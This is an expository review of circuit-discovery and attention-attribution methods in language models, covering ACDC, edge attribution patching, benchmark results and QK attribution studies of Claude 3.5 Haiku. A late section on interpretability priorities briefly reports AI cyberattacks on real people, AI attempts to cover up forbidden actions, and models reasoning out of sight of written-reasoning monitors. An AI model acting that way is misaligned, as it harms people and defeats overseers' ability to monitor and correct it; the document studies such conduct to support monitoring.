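One test of ACDC used GPT-2 small's circuit for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge it tests. Its result can also depend on the order of the tests. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other, so the finished circuit doesn't show that either would have been enough.

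In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on the IOI task by changing the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. With a fixed threshold, the circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate patching runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of patching an edge on a metric L, such as the logit difference, by

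change in L ≈ (e_corr − e_clean)^T ∂L/∂e_clean

where e_clean and e_corr are the vectors that pass along the edge on the two prompts. The gradient, ∂L/∂e_clean, gives the rate at which L responds to a tiny change in each entry of the vector. The formula assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to e_corr. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply the numbers for every edge at once. The researcher then averages the size of the estimate over many pairs of prompts and keeps the k edges with the highest scores.

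EAP recovered the circuits found by hand better than ACDC on two of three tasks, although its estimates for individual edges were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice the true size. A rough ranking was evidently enough to pick out most of the important edges. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the result, so Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC.

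Edge attribution patching (EAP) can't use KL divergence from the full model's output as its metric. On the clean prompt this divergence is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

### Why saturated attention misleads the gradient

A gradient can also be close to zero for a very important edge, which is a particular problem for queries and keys. If a position's attention weight is a, then a small increase in its score raises the weight at a rate of a(1 − a), which is almost zero when a is close to 1 because the softmax is saturated.

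If a head attends to two positions with scores of 10 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.99995, which changes by only about 0.000045 per unit of score. If the corrupted prompt lowers the score from 10 to 0, the weight falls to 0.5. EAP would predict a fall of 10 × 0.000045, or about 0.0005, roughly a thousand times too small. An edge that is the only reason the head attends to the first position could therefore rank near the bottom. Edges into the values don't have this problem at the head itself, since its output is linear in the values.

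Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) modified EAP to use integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, was meant to produce more faithful circuits, according to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). As Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it, the method averages the gradient over m points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs:

score = (e_corr − e_clean)^T (1/m) Σ_i (∂L/∂e at point i)

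In the example above, if five points gave scores of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, the average rate would be about 0.05 and the predicted fall would be 0.499, which is almost exactly right. The KL divergence also becomes usable, because its gradient is generally not zero at the intermediate points.

The method requires a forward and a backward pass for each point. Its intermediate inputs are blends of two prompts' embeddings, which don't occur in real text. Like EAP, it scores each edge separately, so it can underrate two edges when either can substitute for the other.

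### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Agreement with a hand-made circuit is an imperfect test because the hand-made circuit may be incomplete. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) instead scores how circuits of different sizes perform when everything outside them is ablated. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the circuit's average performance as a fraction of the model's. It can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name-movers. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between the circuit's performance and the model's, so 0 is best. A method can select different edges for each score.

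Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, reported these leaderboard results, given here as CPR / CMD:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Patching each edge | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
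| UGS (learns which edges to keep) | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |
| IPE (patches whole paths) | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

No method was best in every case. EAP-IG came closest to reproducing the behaviour of the open language model Qwen-2.5 on both tasks, and did much better there than patching each edge. IPE, which follows complete routes from the embedding to the logits, was among the best on GPT-2 small but did poorly on Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect this is because it found too few edges in the deeper model. On GPT-2 small, IPE recovered 97.5 per cent of the nodes in the IOI circuit found by hand, but only 47.6 per cent of the edges.

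*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC and EAP-IG to find circuits that continue a repeated sequence in Pythia models, and ACDC did better. At equal circuit sizes, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, while EAP-IG's kept 2 to 15 per cent. Makou and colleagues point out that choosing the top edges one by one can leave pieces that don't connect.

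### Tracing queries, keys and values without interventions

All of these methods except random selection compare activations, change them or learn a mask. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, instead trace connections from one ordinary run of the model. Their algorithm, UNPACK, fixes all attention weights and MLP activations at their values from that run. It first credits each component with its direct contribution to the logit or a logit difference. It then divides a head's credit among the positions it attended to, in proportion to what each position added to the head's output.

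At each of those positions, UNPACK passes the credit back to earlier components by three routes. Let c_jk be what component j wrote at position k, so that x_k is the sum of these vectors. For a head that attends from q to k, component j's share on each route is proportional to:

- queries: c_jq^T W_QK x_k
- keys: x_q^T W_QK c_jk
- values: (W_V c_jk)^T (W_V x_k)

The process repeats until all the credit reaches the embeddings. UNPACK divides up the attention scores that produce the pattern, so it also accounts for where a head attends, unlike the frozen-pattern method of Elhage and colleagues.

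On 100 IOI prompts, the algorithm recovered the main connections that Wang and colleagues had found, through the same query, key and value inputs. S-inhibition heads appeared every time among the heads feeding the name-movers' queries, with a median rank of 1, but only 48 per cent of the time among those feeding the name-movers' keys, with a median rank of 10. Duplicate-token and induction heads ranked highest among the heads feeding the S-inhibition heads' values, and previous-token heads ranked third among those feeding the induction heads' keys.

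These rankings leave out the first layer, whose components received high credit whether or not the prompt contained a repeated name. One reason may be that UNPACK divides the raw score for a single position, so a component gets credit even if it raises the scores for all positions equally, which has no effect on attention. To distinguish such components from the circuit, the researchers had to compare the IOI prompts with prompts that have three different names. On the prompts with three different names, components in the known circuit appeared less often, by 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6, while those in the first layer hardly changed.

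UNPACK also gives each of the three routes exactly a third of the credit, so it can't measure whether a head's queries matter more than its values, although it can identify what feeds the queries. High credit doesn't prove that a component is necessary either, and testing that still requires an intervention.

### Scores depend on how the researcher ablates

*Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reported that the same circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on the method of ablation, and that a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs.

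Makou and colleagues found circuits for choosing between "is" and "are" after a subject and a misleading second noun. The circuits kept about 90 per cent of the model's accuracy when values from corrupted prompts replaced everything outside them. When zeros were used instead, their accuracy was between 33 and 51 per cent, no better than guessing. Zeros worked better when Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered those circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with corrupted prompts.

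The result of an evaluation also depends on whether it keeps only the selected edges. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected edge, which includes much more of the model. For one small set of edges in Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy from about 12 to 97 per cent.

The choice of training objective affects how consistent the circuits look. Chen, Jin and colleagues used Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges, on the IOI task. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The lowest overlap was 0.34 when they trained the mask to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, and 0.06 when they trained it only to get the right name.

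### Comparing a proposed circuit with random heads

Ablating almost any group of heads does some damage, so ablating a proposed circuit should do more damage than ablating a random group of the same size. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, applied this test to groups found by a statistical method that takes little compute. For each input, Xu recorded whether each head's largest attention weight was above or below that head's median, then clustered heads that tended to be above their medians on the same inputs. Xu used known head types to choose which cluster to test.

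Xu compared each cluster with five random groups. One cluster in OLMo 1B, an open language model, consisted of five first-layer heads. Removing them raised the prediction error on repeated random sequences by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random groups from the same layer. The difference was 1.8 standard deviations, and the intact model got 1 per cent of these sequences right, so this case is weak evidence for a working induction circuit.

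Clusters in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B passed the test on both artificial and natural text, though the strength of the result depended on the measure. On natural text, the effect of the Pythia 1B cluster was 1.95 standard deviations beyond that of the random groups when measured by prediction error, but 52.5 when measured by the logit of the correct token. These standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from only five random groups.

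The method failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Xu first sorted the inputs by which blocks they used. The resulting clusters of heads matched known head types about 3 standard deviations better than clusters from randomly sorted inputs. But removing the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions, so heads that are active together need not form a circuit.

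### Are discovered circuits arbitrary?

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that a task has no unique circuit. They trained masks to find small subgraphs that perform a task when everything else is set to zero, and added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier results. On the IOI task, they found two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name higher every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Twenty runs produced accurate subgraphs, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

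They also prove that such alternatives exist under certain assumptions, including that the edges' effects roughly add up and that the right answer scores higher than the others by a large enough margin. A large model has so many subsets of edges that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same output. The proof doesn't show that the intact model relies on all of these alternatives.

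The figures are consistent with a shared core. The two subgraphs share 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected for random sets of the same sizes. Twenty random sets would almost certainly have no edge in common, but the twenty subgraphs share 11, and those 11 edges alone achieved more than 90 per cent accuracy. Removing the first subgraph also reduced the model's accuracy to 46 per cent, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's edges remained. If the second were an independent backup, accuracy should have fallen less.

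The smallest subgraph they found has three edges. The embedding feeds the first MLP layer, which feeds the values of head 10.7, which writes to the logits. This subgraph reached 86.7 per cent accuracy. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name-movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. Here its queries and keys receive no input, so it must attend equally to every position. The subject's name occurs twice and the indirect object's once, so the head probably lowers the subject's logit about twice as much. That would give the right answer without the QK computation that directs the name-movers in the full model, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

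When the researchers prohibited these three edges, the search could no longer find a subgraph with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the whole task, but it could when they treated the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, as separate tasks. Franco and colleagues had found different circuits for the two orders, so some of the variety may reflect real differences between prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods can't reveal such differences because they return a single circuit for all the prompts.

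Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They varied only how common the tokens in a repeated sequence were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times on each condition, with new sequences each time, which gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models. For the last column below, they added the edges specific to one band to the edges common to all five conditions. The column shows the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions as a percentage of the gain on that band.

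| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Most of the variation came from repeating the search rather than from changing the frequency. Only 1 or 2 per cent of the band-specific edges appeared in all three runs, compared with 57 to 82 per cent of the edges common to all conditions. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance.

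A shared core could be components that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani found this problem when they compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When they used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their task, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they varied greatly from one prompt to the next.

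The core that Makou and colleagues found looks more specific, at least in its attention heads. In every model, the odds of belonging to the core were 3.7 to 14.4 times as high for previous-token heads as for other heads. All 25 heads with the typical induction pattern in Pythia-1.4B belonged to the core. Heads that attend mainly to the first token don't help with copying, and they were under-represented in the core. The induction heads also had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in their layers did, as the two-step account of induction predicts.

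To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and recall a memorised answer when given another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The circuits for copying and recall had an overlap of only 0.21, and edges specific to one gave no benefit on the other.

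Different training runs can place the same mechanism in different heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, and each version used different heads. In one version, removing the four identified heads cut accuracy from 96 to about 20 per cent, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect.

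The evidence for a shared mechanism in the Pythia models comes from two simple tasks, copying and subject–verb agreement. The graphs also give each head a single input, so Pythia-160M has 11,467 edges, compared with 32,491 for GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers and heads. Two circuits could therefore share an edge even if one used it to change where a head attends and the other used it to change what the head moves.

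## Names and multiple-choice answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku: which features draw a head's attention

Most automated searches treat heads and MLP layers as single units, so a person still has to work out what passes between them. Circuits built from features can make this easier, because researchers have already labelled many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, a software library for finding such circuits. They describe a feature circuit as a directed graph that connects the features causally responsible for a model's output.

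Anthropic has applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model released in 2024. The first graphs showed what information attention heads moved between positions, but not why the heads attended to those positions. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers also began to trace attention scores back to features. They used this to study how the model copies names and picks answers to multiple-choice questions.

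### What the first attribution graphs left out

An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. In Anthropic's first graphs, the features came from cross-layer transcoders, which replace the model's MLP layers. Each transcoder feature reads and writes at a single position, so one position can influence another only through attention heads.

The researchers froze the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues had done in their toy models, to give each edge a single number. One feature's influence on another is then linear, and the edge's number is the sum of the contributions from all the heads and chains of heads that connect them. This number doesn't show which heads carried the influence or why they attended where they did.

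Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the final "Sally" logit. The edge correctly shows that the model copied the name, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts, because choosing where to attend is the main part of the computation.

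### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Their solution, QK attribution, divides an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. It starts with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, which write the vectors at the attending and attended positions as

x_q = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + ε_q

x_k = Σ_j g_j d_j + b + ε_k

Here f_i and g_j are the strengths of the features at the two positions, d_i and d_j are their directions, and b is the autoencoder's constant vector, or bias. The errors ε_q and ε_k are whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Substituting both lines into the formula for the attention score gives

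score = (Σ_i f_i d_i + b + ε_q)^T W_QK (Σ_j g_j d_j + b + ε_k) / sqrt(d_head)

Multiplying out the brackets produces nine kinds of term, which add up to the score:

| Query side | With key feature j | With key bias | With key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature i | f_i g_j d_i^T W_QK d_j | f_i d_i^T W_QK b | f_i d_i^T W_QK ε_k |
| Bias | g_j b^T W_QK d_j | b^T W_QK b | b^T W_QK ε_k |
| Error | g_j ε_q^T W_QK d_j | ε_q^T W_QK b | ε_q^T W_QK ε_k |

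Each term is also divided by sqrt(d_head). The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the labels of the features in the largest ones.

The top left entry is usually the most informative. The number d_i^T W_QK d_j depends only on the weights and the dictionary, so it is the same for every prompt. Features i and j contribute to the score as a pair only when i is active at the attending position and j is active at the attended position. A negative contribution reduces attention to the attended position. The terms that pair the query bias with a key feature are also useful, since they show which features draw the head's attention regardless of the current token.

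Franco and colleagues had also split attention scores into parts, but they used directions taken from each head's own W_QK and had to interpret each one afterwards. QK attribution uses the same dictionary of features for all heads, so a researcher can trace a feature from the head that writes it to another head whose keys read it.

The formula needs some adjustment for layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings, but Kamath and colleagues say the basic idea extends to all the common types of attention they know of.

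### Finding which heads carried an influence

A model has many heads, and explaining the attention pattern of each one would be of little use without knowing which of them mattered for the prompt. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading, which is the contribution of one head to one edge. Take a source feature with strength a_s and direction v_s, and a target feature in the next layer with strength a_t and direction v_t. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

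Σ_h a_s a_t (v_t^T W_OV^h v_s) A^h_ts

where A^h_ts is the attention weight of head h from the target's position to the source's. Each term in the sum is the loading of one head. A head needs both a high attention weight and a W_OV that turns the source's direction into the target's. For example, suppose that both features have a strength of 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 whose W_OV contributes 0.1 has a loading of 0.09. Another head with a weight of only 0.3 whose W_OV contributes 1 has a loading of 0.3, so it matters more to this edge even though its attention is weaker.

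This formula works only for features in adjacent layers. If the features are further apart, the influence can pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each layer offers 13 choices, because the signal can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream. Over ten layers, that makes 13^10 (about 138 billion) routes, not counting the intermediate positions at which a chain could stop.

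The solution is to put features at every layer, so that each edge covers just one attention layer. Kamath and colleagues call this checkpointing. An edge can still involve several heads in the same layer, but not a chain of heads across layers. They tried three ways to do it:

- Replacing attention layers with multitoken transcoders. As the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, explains, such a transcoder reads the residual stream over the whole context and can predict the attention layer's output from it.
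- Training sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer and adding their features to the graph.
- Training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer.

The researchers chose the third because errors in the other two built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph. But unlike the original graphs, these don't replace the MLP layers with something linear, so the researchers use gradients to estimate influences through those layers. The resulting edges may not apply to even slightly different prompts.

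### Why the model attends to "Sally"

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found a version of both steps of induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but with features more general than individual tokens. In literal induction, a previous-token head would write "Aunt" at the "Sally" position, and an induction head at the second "Aunt" would then attend to "Sally" by matching on that information.

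The first step takes place between the first "Aunt" and "Sally". Many edges connect these two tokens, and most appear to turn an "Aunt" feature into a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". Nearly all the strong edges pass through the same group of heads, whose attention scores come mostly from query-side features for first names paired with key-side features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". By contrast, the previous-token head in a toy model mostly attends one position back regardless of the words. Position may still matter here, since in a text with several titles "Sally" should attend to the nearest one, but Kamath and colleagues left this question for later.

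In the second step, a small set of heads at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" and turns "Sally" features into "say Sally" features, which raise that name's logit. The attention scores of these heads seem to favour names in general, and particularly the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They changed the strength of the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in those heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits still received the original vector, so the heads could have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. Removing the features from the keys stopped the copying completely, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. The change in attention must therefore have caused the failure.

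Kamath and colleagues probably had to change so many heads because of self-repair, which also occurs in the indirect object circuit. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head begins to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

### Two matches in one head

A slightly longer name shows that a head can match in two ways at once. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The QK attributions for this prompt have the following pattern:

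| Query side | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt/uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Name of aunt/uncle | weak | strong |

The weak entries rule out a comparison along a single direction. With only one direction, each entry would be a number for the query feature times a number for the key feature, so the product of the entries on one diagonal would equal the product on the other. If the strong entries were 4 and 9, for instance, the other two would have to multiply to 36, so at least one of them would be 6 or more. Since both are weak, the table must have a rank of at least 2.

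Literal induction predicts the upper match. The lower match depends on meaning and would also apply to an aunt with a different name. Either match raises the score of "Sue". Kamath and colleagues describe even this picture as greatly simplified. Another contribution to the score came from the query bias paired with general features for names, which makes these heads tend to attend to names by default.

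### Induction on sound and meaning

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for examining how individual heads behave across a wide range of texts. The researchers used it to find that induction heads in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku often copy literally, while those in the middle layers use looser matches. One of these middle-layer heads appears to match on rhyme.

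In a poem with lines ending in "dream" and "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hasn't appeared earlier, so literal induction can't explain this. The tokenizer splits "gleam" in two, and Luger and colleagues traced the head's attention from the second part. They also applied the same kind of analysis to the OV circuit, dividing the head's output into pairs of features at the attended position and features that it writes. These are the strongest pairs, next to their equivalents in literal induction:

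| | Query side | Key side | Value side | Output side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal induction, X then Y | current token is X | token after X | current token is Y | say Y |
| Rhyme | "-ea" sound at line end | line break after an "ee" sound | current token is a line break | say line break |

The head differs from a literal induction head only in its QK circuit. Once it has attended to the line break, it copies the line break just as a literal induction head would. It therefore helps to predict that the line will end once the rhyming word has appeared, but doesn't choose that word.

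The same head also performs ordinary induction. At the end of "I'm", it attends to whatever followed an earlier "I'm". Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, words with their opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item in one list with the first item in another. The usual induction score misses these matches because it counts only exact repeats of a token.

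These heads give some support to Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that the induction mechanism could extend to more abstract patterns. A head whose queries and keys represent both exact tokens and broader properties could use the same OV circuit to continue both exact and looser repeats. But the evidence for the rhyme head is weaker than for "Aunt Sally", because it consists of attention patterns and attributions, without an intervention.

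Some heads of this kind change the meaning of what they move instead of copying it. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" (large). Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" features to "large" ones. The attention of these heads depends partly on "opposite" features on the query side. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and started to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

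### Choosing the answer "1945"

Another prompt asks what year the Second World War ended and offers three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The reply begins "Answer: (", and the model then predicts "B" as the next token. As with "Sally", the original attribution graph shows that the model copied "B" from the list of options but not why it chose that letter.

The researchers had already suspected a mechanism with several steps:

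1. An earlier head copies information about the letter "B" to the position of "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
3. At the end of the prompt, a head's query matches the "correct answer" feature, so the head attends to "1945" and moves the information about "B".
4. With this information, later heads can attend to the "B" token itself.

QK attributions support the central part of this account. The edges to the final position pass through a fairly small set of heads, and "correct answer" features on the key side raise these heads' attention scores in two ways. They interact with the query bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. They also interact with query features that are active when the model needs to give a multiple-choice answer, which strengthens this tendency.

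In this mechanism, the OV circuit only has to move the letter stored at the position the head attends to, so it doesn't need any information about history. The "correct answer" feature determines which position that is, so moving the feature to a different option should change the answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature on the key side at option B and, in some runs, also adding it at A or C. The model's answer changed as they varied the strength of these interventions, and they regard this as validating the mechanism.

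The graph indicates that the "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945", and not at "1776", because it combines features for 1945 as the year the war ended with features at the words in the question about the end of the war. The researchers couldn't trace this further because the inputs from other positions were mostly in the error terms. The circuit therefore explains how the model uses the "correct answer" feature, but only part of how that feature becomes active.

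### Harmful framing and the wrong answer

The same heads appear in a study of why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports on 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly when they appeared alone. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, the model's accuracy dropped to 48.1 per cent.

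Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, while a model that identified the right answer and reliably picked the other one would score close to zero. The figure suggests that the framing disrupts the model's normal choice between the options rather than reversing it.

The researchers considered three explanations. The framing might change which answer the model treats as correct, a late step might reverse the heads' correct choice, or something might prevent the heads from attending to the right option. The first didn't fit most cases, because the "correct answer" feature, though weaker overall than without the framing, was still more active on the right option 93 per cent of the time. The second would require the heads to attend mainly to the right option, and often they didn't.

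The third explanation fitted best. On the query side, the researchers found a feature they named "refuse and redirect", which is active in ordinary text when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the QK circuits of the heads that select answers, it interacts negatively with key-side features for harmful phrases. In one such head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of features. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and "correct answer" was negligible, so the framing adds a second, opposing contribution to the same attention score rather than acting on the "correct answer" feature directly.

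Some invented numbers show how this could lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the "correct answer" interaction gives the right option a score of 4 and the wrong one a score of 1. The right option then receives 95 per cent of the attention split between the two. If the harm interaction subtracts 4 from the right option but only 0.5 from the wrong one, their scores become 0 and 0.5, and the right option's share falls to 38 per cent. If it subtracted 4 from both, that share would stay at 95 per cent. The harm interaction can therefore change the answer only if the model represents one option as more harmful than the other.

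The researchers tested the explanation by counteracting the "refuse and redirect" feature, which restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Changing only the queries of some of the heads had the same result, so the effect depends on attention. The heads' attention also shifted back towards the right options overall.

In a second test, making the wrong option look more harmful to the model raised accuracy to 81 per cent, as expected from the invented example. Making the right option look less harmful should also have raised accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. This may be because the model spreads its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so that reducing one feature isn't enough. Error terms also interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers couldn't fully describe.

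Anthropic asks readers to treat the study like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The study found signs of similar interactions when users list medical symptoms or ask for help with a fake invoice. The base model, which had only been pre-trained, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful framing. The behaviour therefore appeared during later training, although the mechanism behind it might already have existed and then spread to new situations.

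### What the scores leave unexplained

QK attribution explains scores, but a head's attention pattern depends on how the scores compare. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 7, of which 3 comes from its general preference for names and 4 from the match on names of aunts. If "Peter" appears elsewhere in the text and scores 3 from the preference for names alone, "Sally" gets about 55 times as much attention. The preference for names raises both names above ordinary words, but it doesn't affect the ratio of attention between them. A list of the contributions at "Sally" alone doesn't show this.

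The researcher can run the attribution at every position and compare the results, which also reveals negative contributions, such as the one from harmful phrases. So far, someone has to look through the results by hand, because Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the ones that mattered.

Error terms cause a different problem because they have no labels. A large term pairing a feature with an error shows that the score depends on something outside the dictionary, but doesn't identify what that is. For the "1945" question, this affected the graph's edges as well as the scores.

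Kamath and colleagues label a head by its role on the prompt they are studying and don't expect it to have only that role elsewhere. For example, the ordinary text examples that most strongly activate the answer-selection head include no multiple-choice questions.

### Finding shared directions without a dictionary

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues study the same question with a method that doesn't need a dictionary of features. They look for small groups of directions in a head's queries and keys, where each group corresponds to a single property.

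A covariance between queries and keys records which directions in the queries tend to be large together with which directions in the keys. A contrastive covariance is the difference between two of these. With q for the query W_Q x_q and k for the key W_K x_k, it has the form

ΔC = E[q k^T, property matches] − E[q k^T, property does not match]

where E is an average over pairs of tokens. For instance, the first average could cover pairs in which both tokens name fruit or both name animals, and the second could cover pairs with one of each. Anything that the two sets of pairs have in common cancels out, including a head's general preference for nouns. If the rest has a low rank, a few directions are enough to describe how the head compares categories.

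Lee and colleagues first studied the method mathematically and experimentally in a simplified setting, then applied it to large language models. There they found subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model keeps track of which items in a text belong together. The attention score is high when the features of a query and a key align in these subspaces, so the researchers can divide the score among the subspaces. The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt similarly has one match on a token and a separate one on a kind of name.

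Unlike QK attribution, a contrastive covariance doesn't require training a large dictionary, such as the one with 10 million features that Luger and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also avoids the errors a dictionary introduces. But the researcher has to choose a property in advance and find pairs of tokens that differ in it, whereas QK attribution can reveal interactions that nobody was looking for. A researcher who compared only right and wrong answers might have missed the interaction between harmful phrases and "refuse and redirect".

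### A change of priorities at Anthropic

Attribution graphs are part of a long-term programme in which Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now puts more emphasis on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models work at other levels of abstraction.

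One reason Lindsey gives is that safety work already needs interpretability. Researchers want to understand cases where a model misbehaves, detect them during training and use, and predict how training will affect its later behaviour.

Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because more capable models can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop ways to monitor a model's internal activations.

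The team has also spent much of its recent effort investigating incidents, including AI cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what a model was representing internally when it acted, or which parts of the context influenced its decision.

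## Heads that compare: true statements, cities and countries, and line lengths

The answer-selection heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to an option because earlier layers have marked it as correct. Other heads in the same model test for a relation themselves, using their QK circuits to compare the contents of two positions. The attention weight depends on whether the relation holds. That weight scales what the OV circuit writes, so later layers can read the result from the head's output.

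### Is a banana yellow?

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question, which is how they had expected it to answer.

Kamath and colleagues traced both answers back through attribution graphs. "Yes" depended on a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" on a feature for discordant statements. Both received strong inputs from features at the "banana" token, which were mostly general noun features, with some specific to bananas. These inputs differed slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. However, different attention heads carried them. The researchers call the heads that were active on the yellow prompt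 concordance heads, and those active on the red prompt discordance heads.

QK attribution explained the difference. Both kinds of head can attend from the colour word to "banana", but the same pairs of features affect their scores in opposite ways:

| Query side | Key side | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | banana | raises score | lowers score |
| red | banana | lowers score | raises score |

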